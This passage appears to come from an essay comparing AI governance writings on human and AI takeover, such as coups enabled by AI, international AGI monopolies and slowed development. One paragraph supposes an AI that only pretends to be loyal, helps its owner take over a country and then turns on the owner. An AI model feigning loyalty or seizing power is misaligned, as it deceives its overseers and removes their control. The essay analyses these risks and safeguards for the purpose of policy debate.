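| *AI-Enabled Coups* | Makes it worse | Only within one country | A leader or small group | Enough for the AI to obey them | Audits, rules and shared access |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, on human takeover | Yes | No | Whoever controls the AI | Yes | Agreements and shared access in advance |
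| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Yes | Rivals fear one and prevent it | A state, or an AI it can't control | Uncertain | Threat of sabotage |

The assumptions remain a better reason to worry about people seizing power than one might expect, because a coup in one country requires a smaller advantage than conquering the world. A coup leader may also start with an army, a budget and legal authority, which an AI would have to get by theft, trade or persuasion.

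People who fear that someone will use AI to seize power usually assume that alignment works, but an AI that only pretended to be loyal could also help its owner take over a country. If it then turned on the owner, the human takeover they fear would be followed by the AI takeover that others fear.

The safeguards conflict most over obedience, because an AI that always obeys can't refuse to help with a coup. A system could guard against both dangers if it refused illegal orders but never resisted being corrected or switched off. Such refusals would stop an official who has no other way to carry out the order, but not one who can replace the system with a more compliant copy.

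There is a similar conflict over how many projects there should be. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop all of them, and Bostrom notes that their ban would cover research on better algorithms as well as the computers. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the follow-up to *AI 2027*, takes a middle course, proposing about a decade of slower, transparent development. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarized an interview with Kokotajlo about the plan, write that it is meant to buy time for alignment while avoiding "concentrating unprecedented power in a few hands."

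Others would accept a monopoly if enough countries shared it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that most of the benefit would come from giving one international project a monopoly on AGI while making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. This is close to Bostrom's original case for the singleton, and it raises Caplan's worry about a world tyranny again.

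A company with a six-month lead could spend those months testing its AI, as Bostrom hopes. Its chief executive could also use them to gain power while nobody else had a system that could stop it. If the company kept its work secret, outsiders would struggle to tell which was happening, so a company that wants time for safety should have to let inspectors in.
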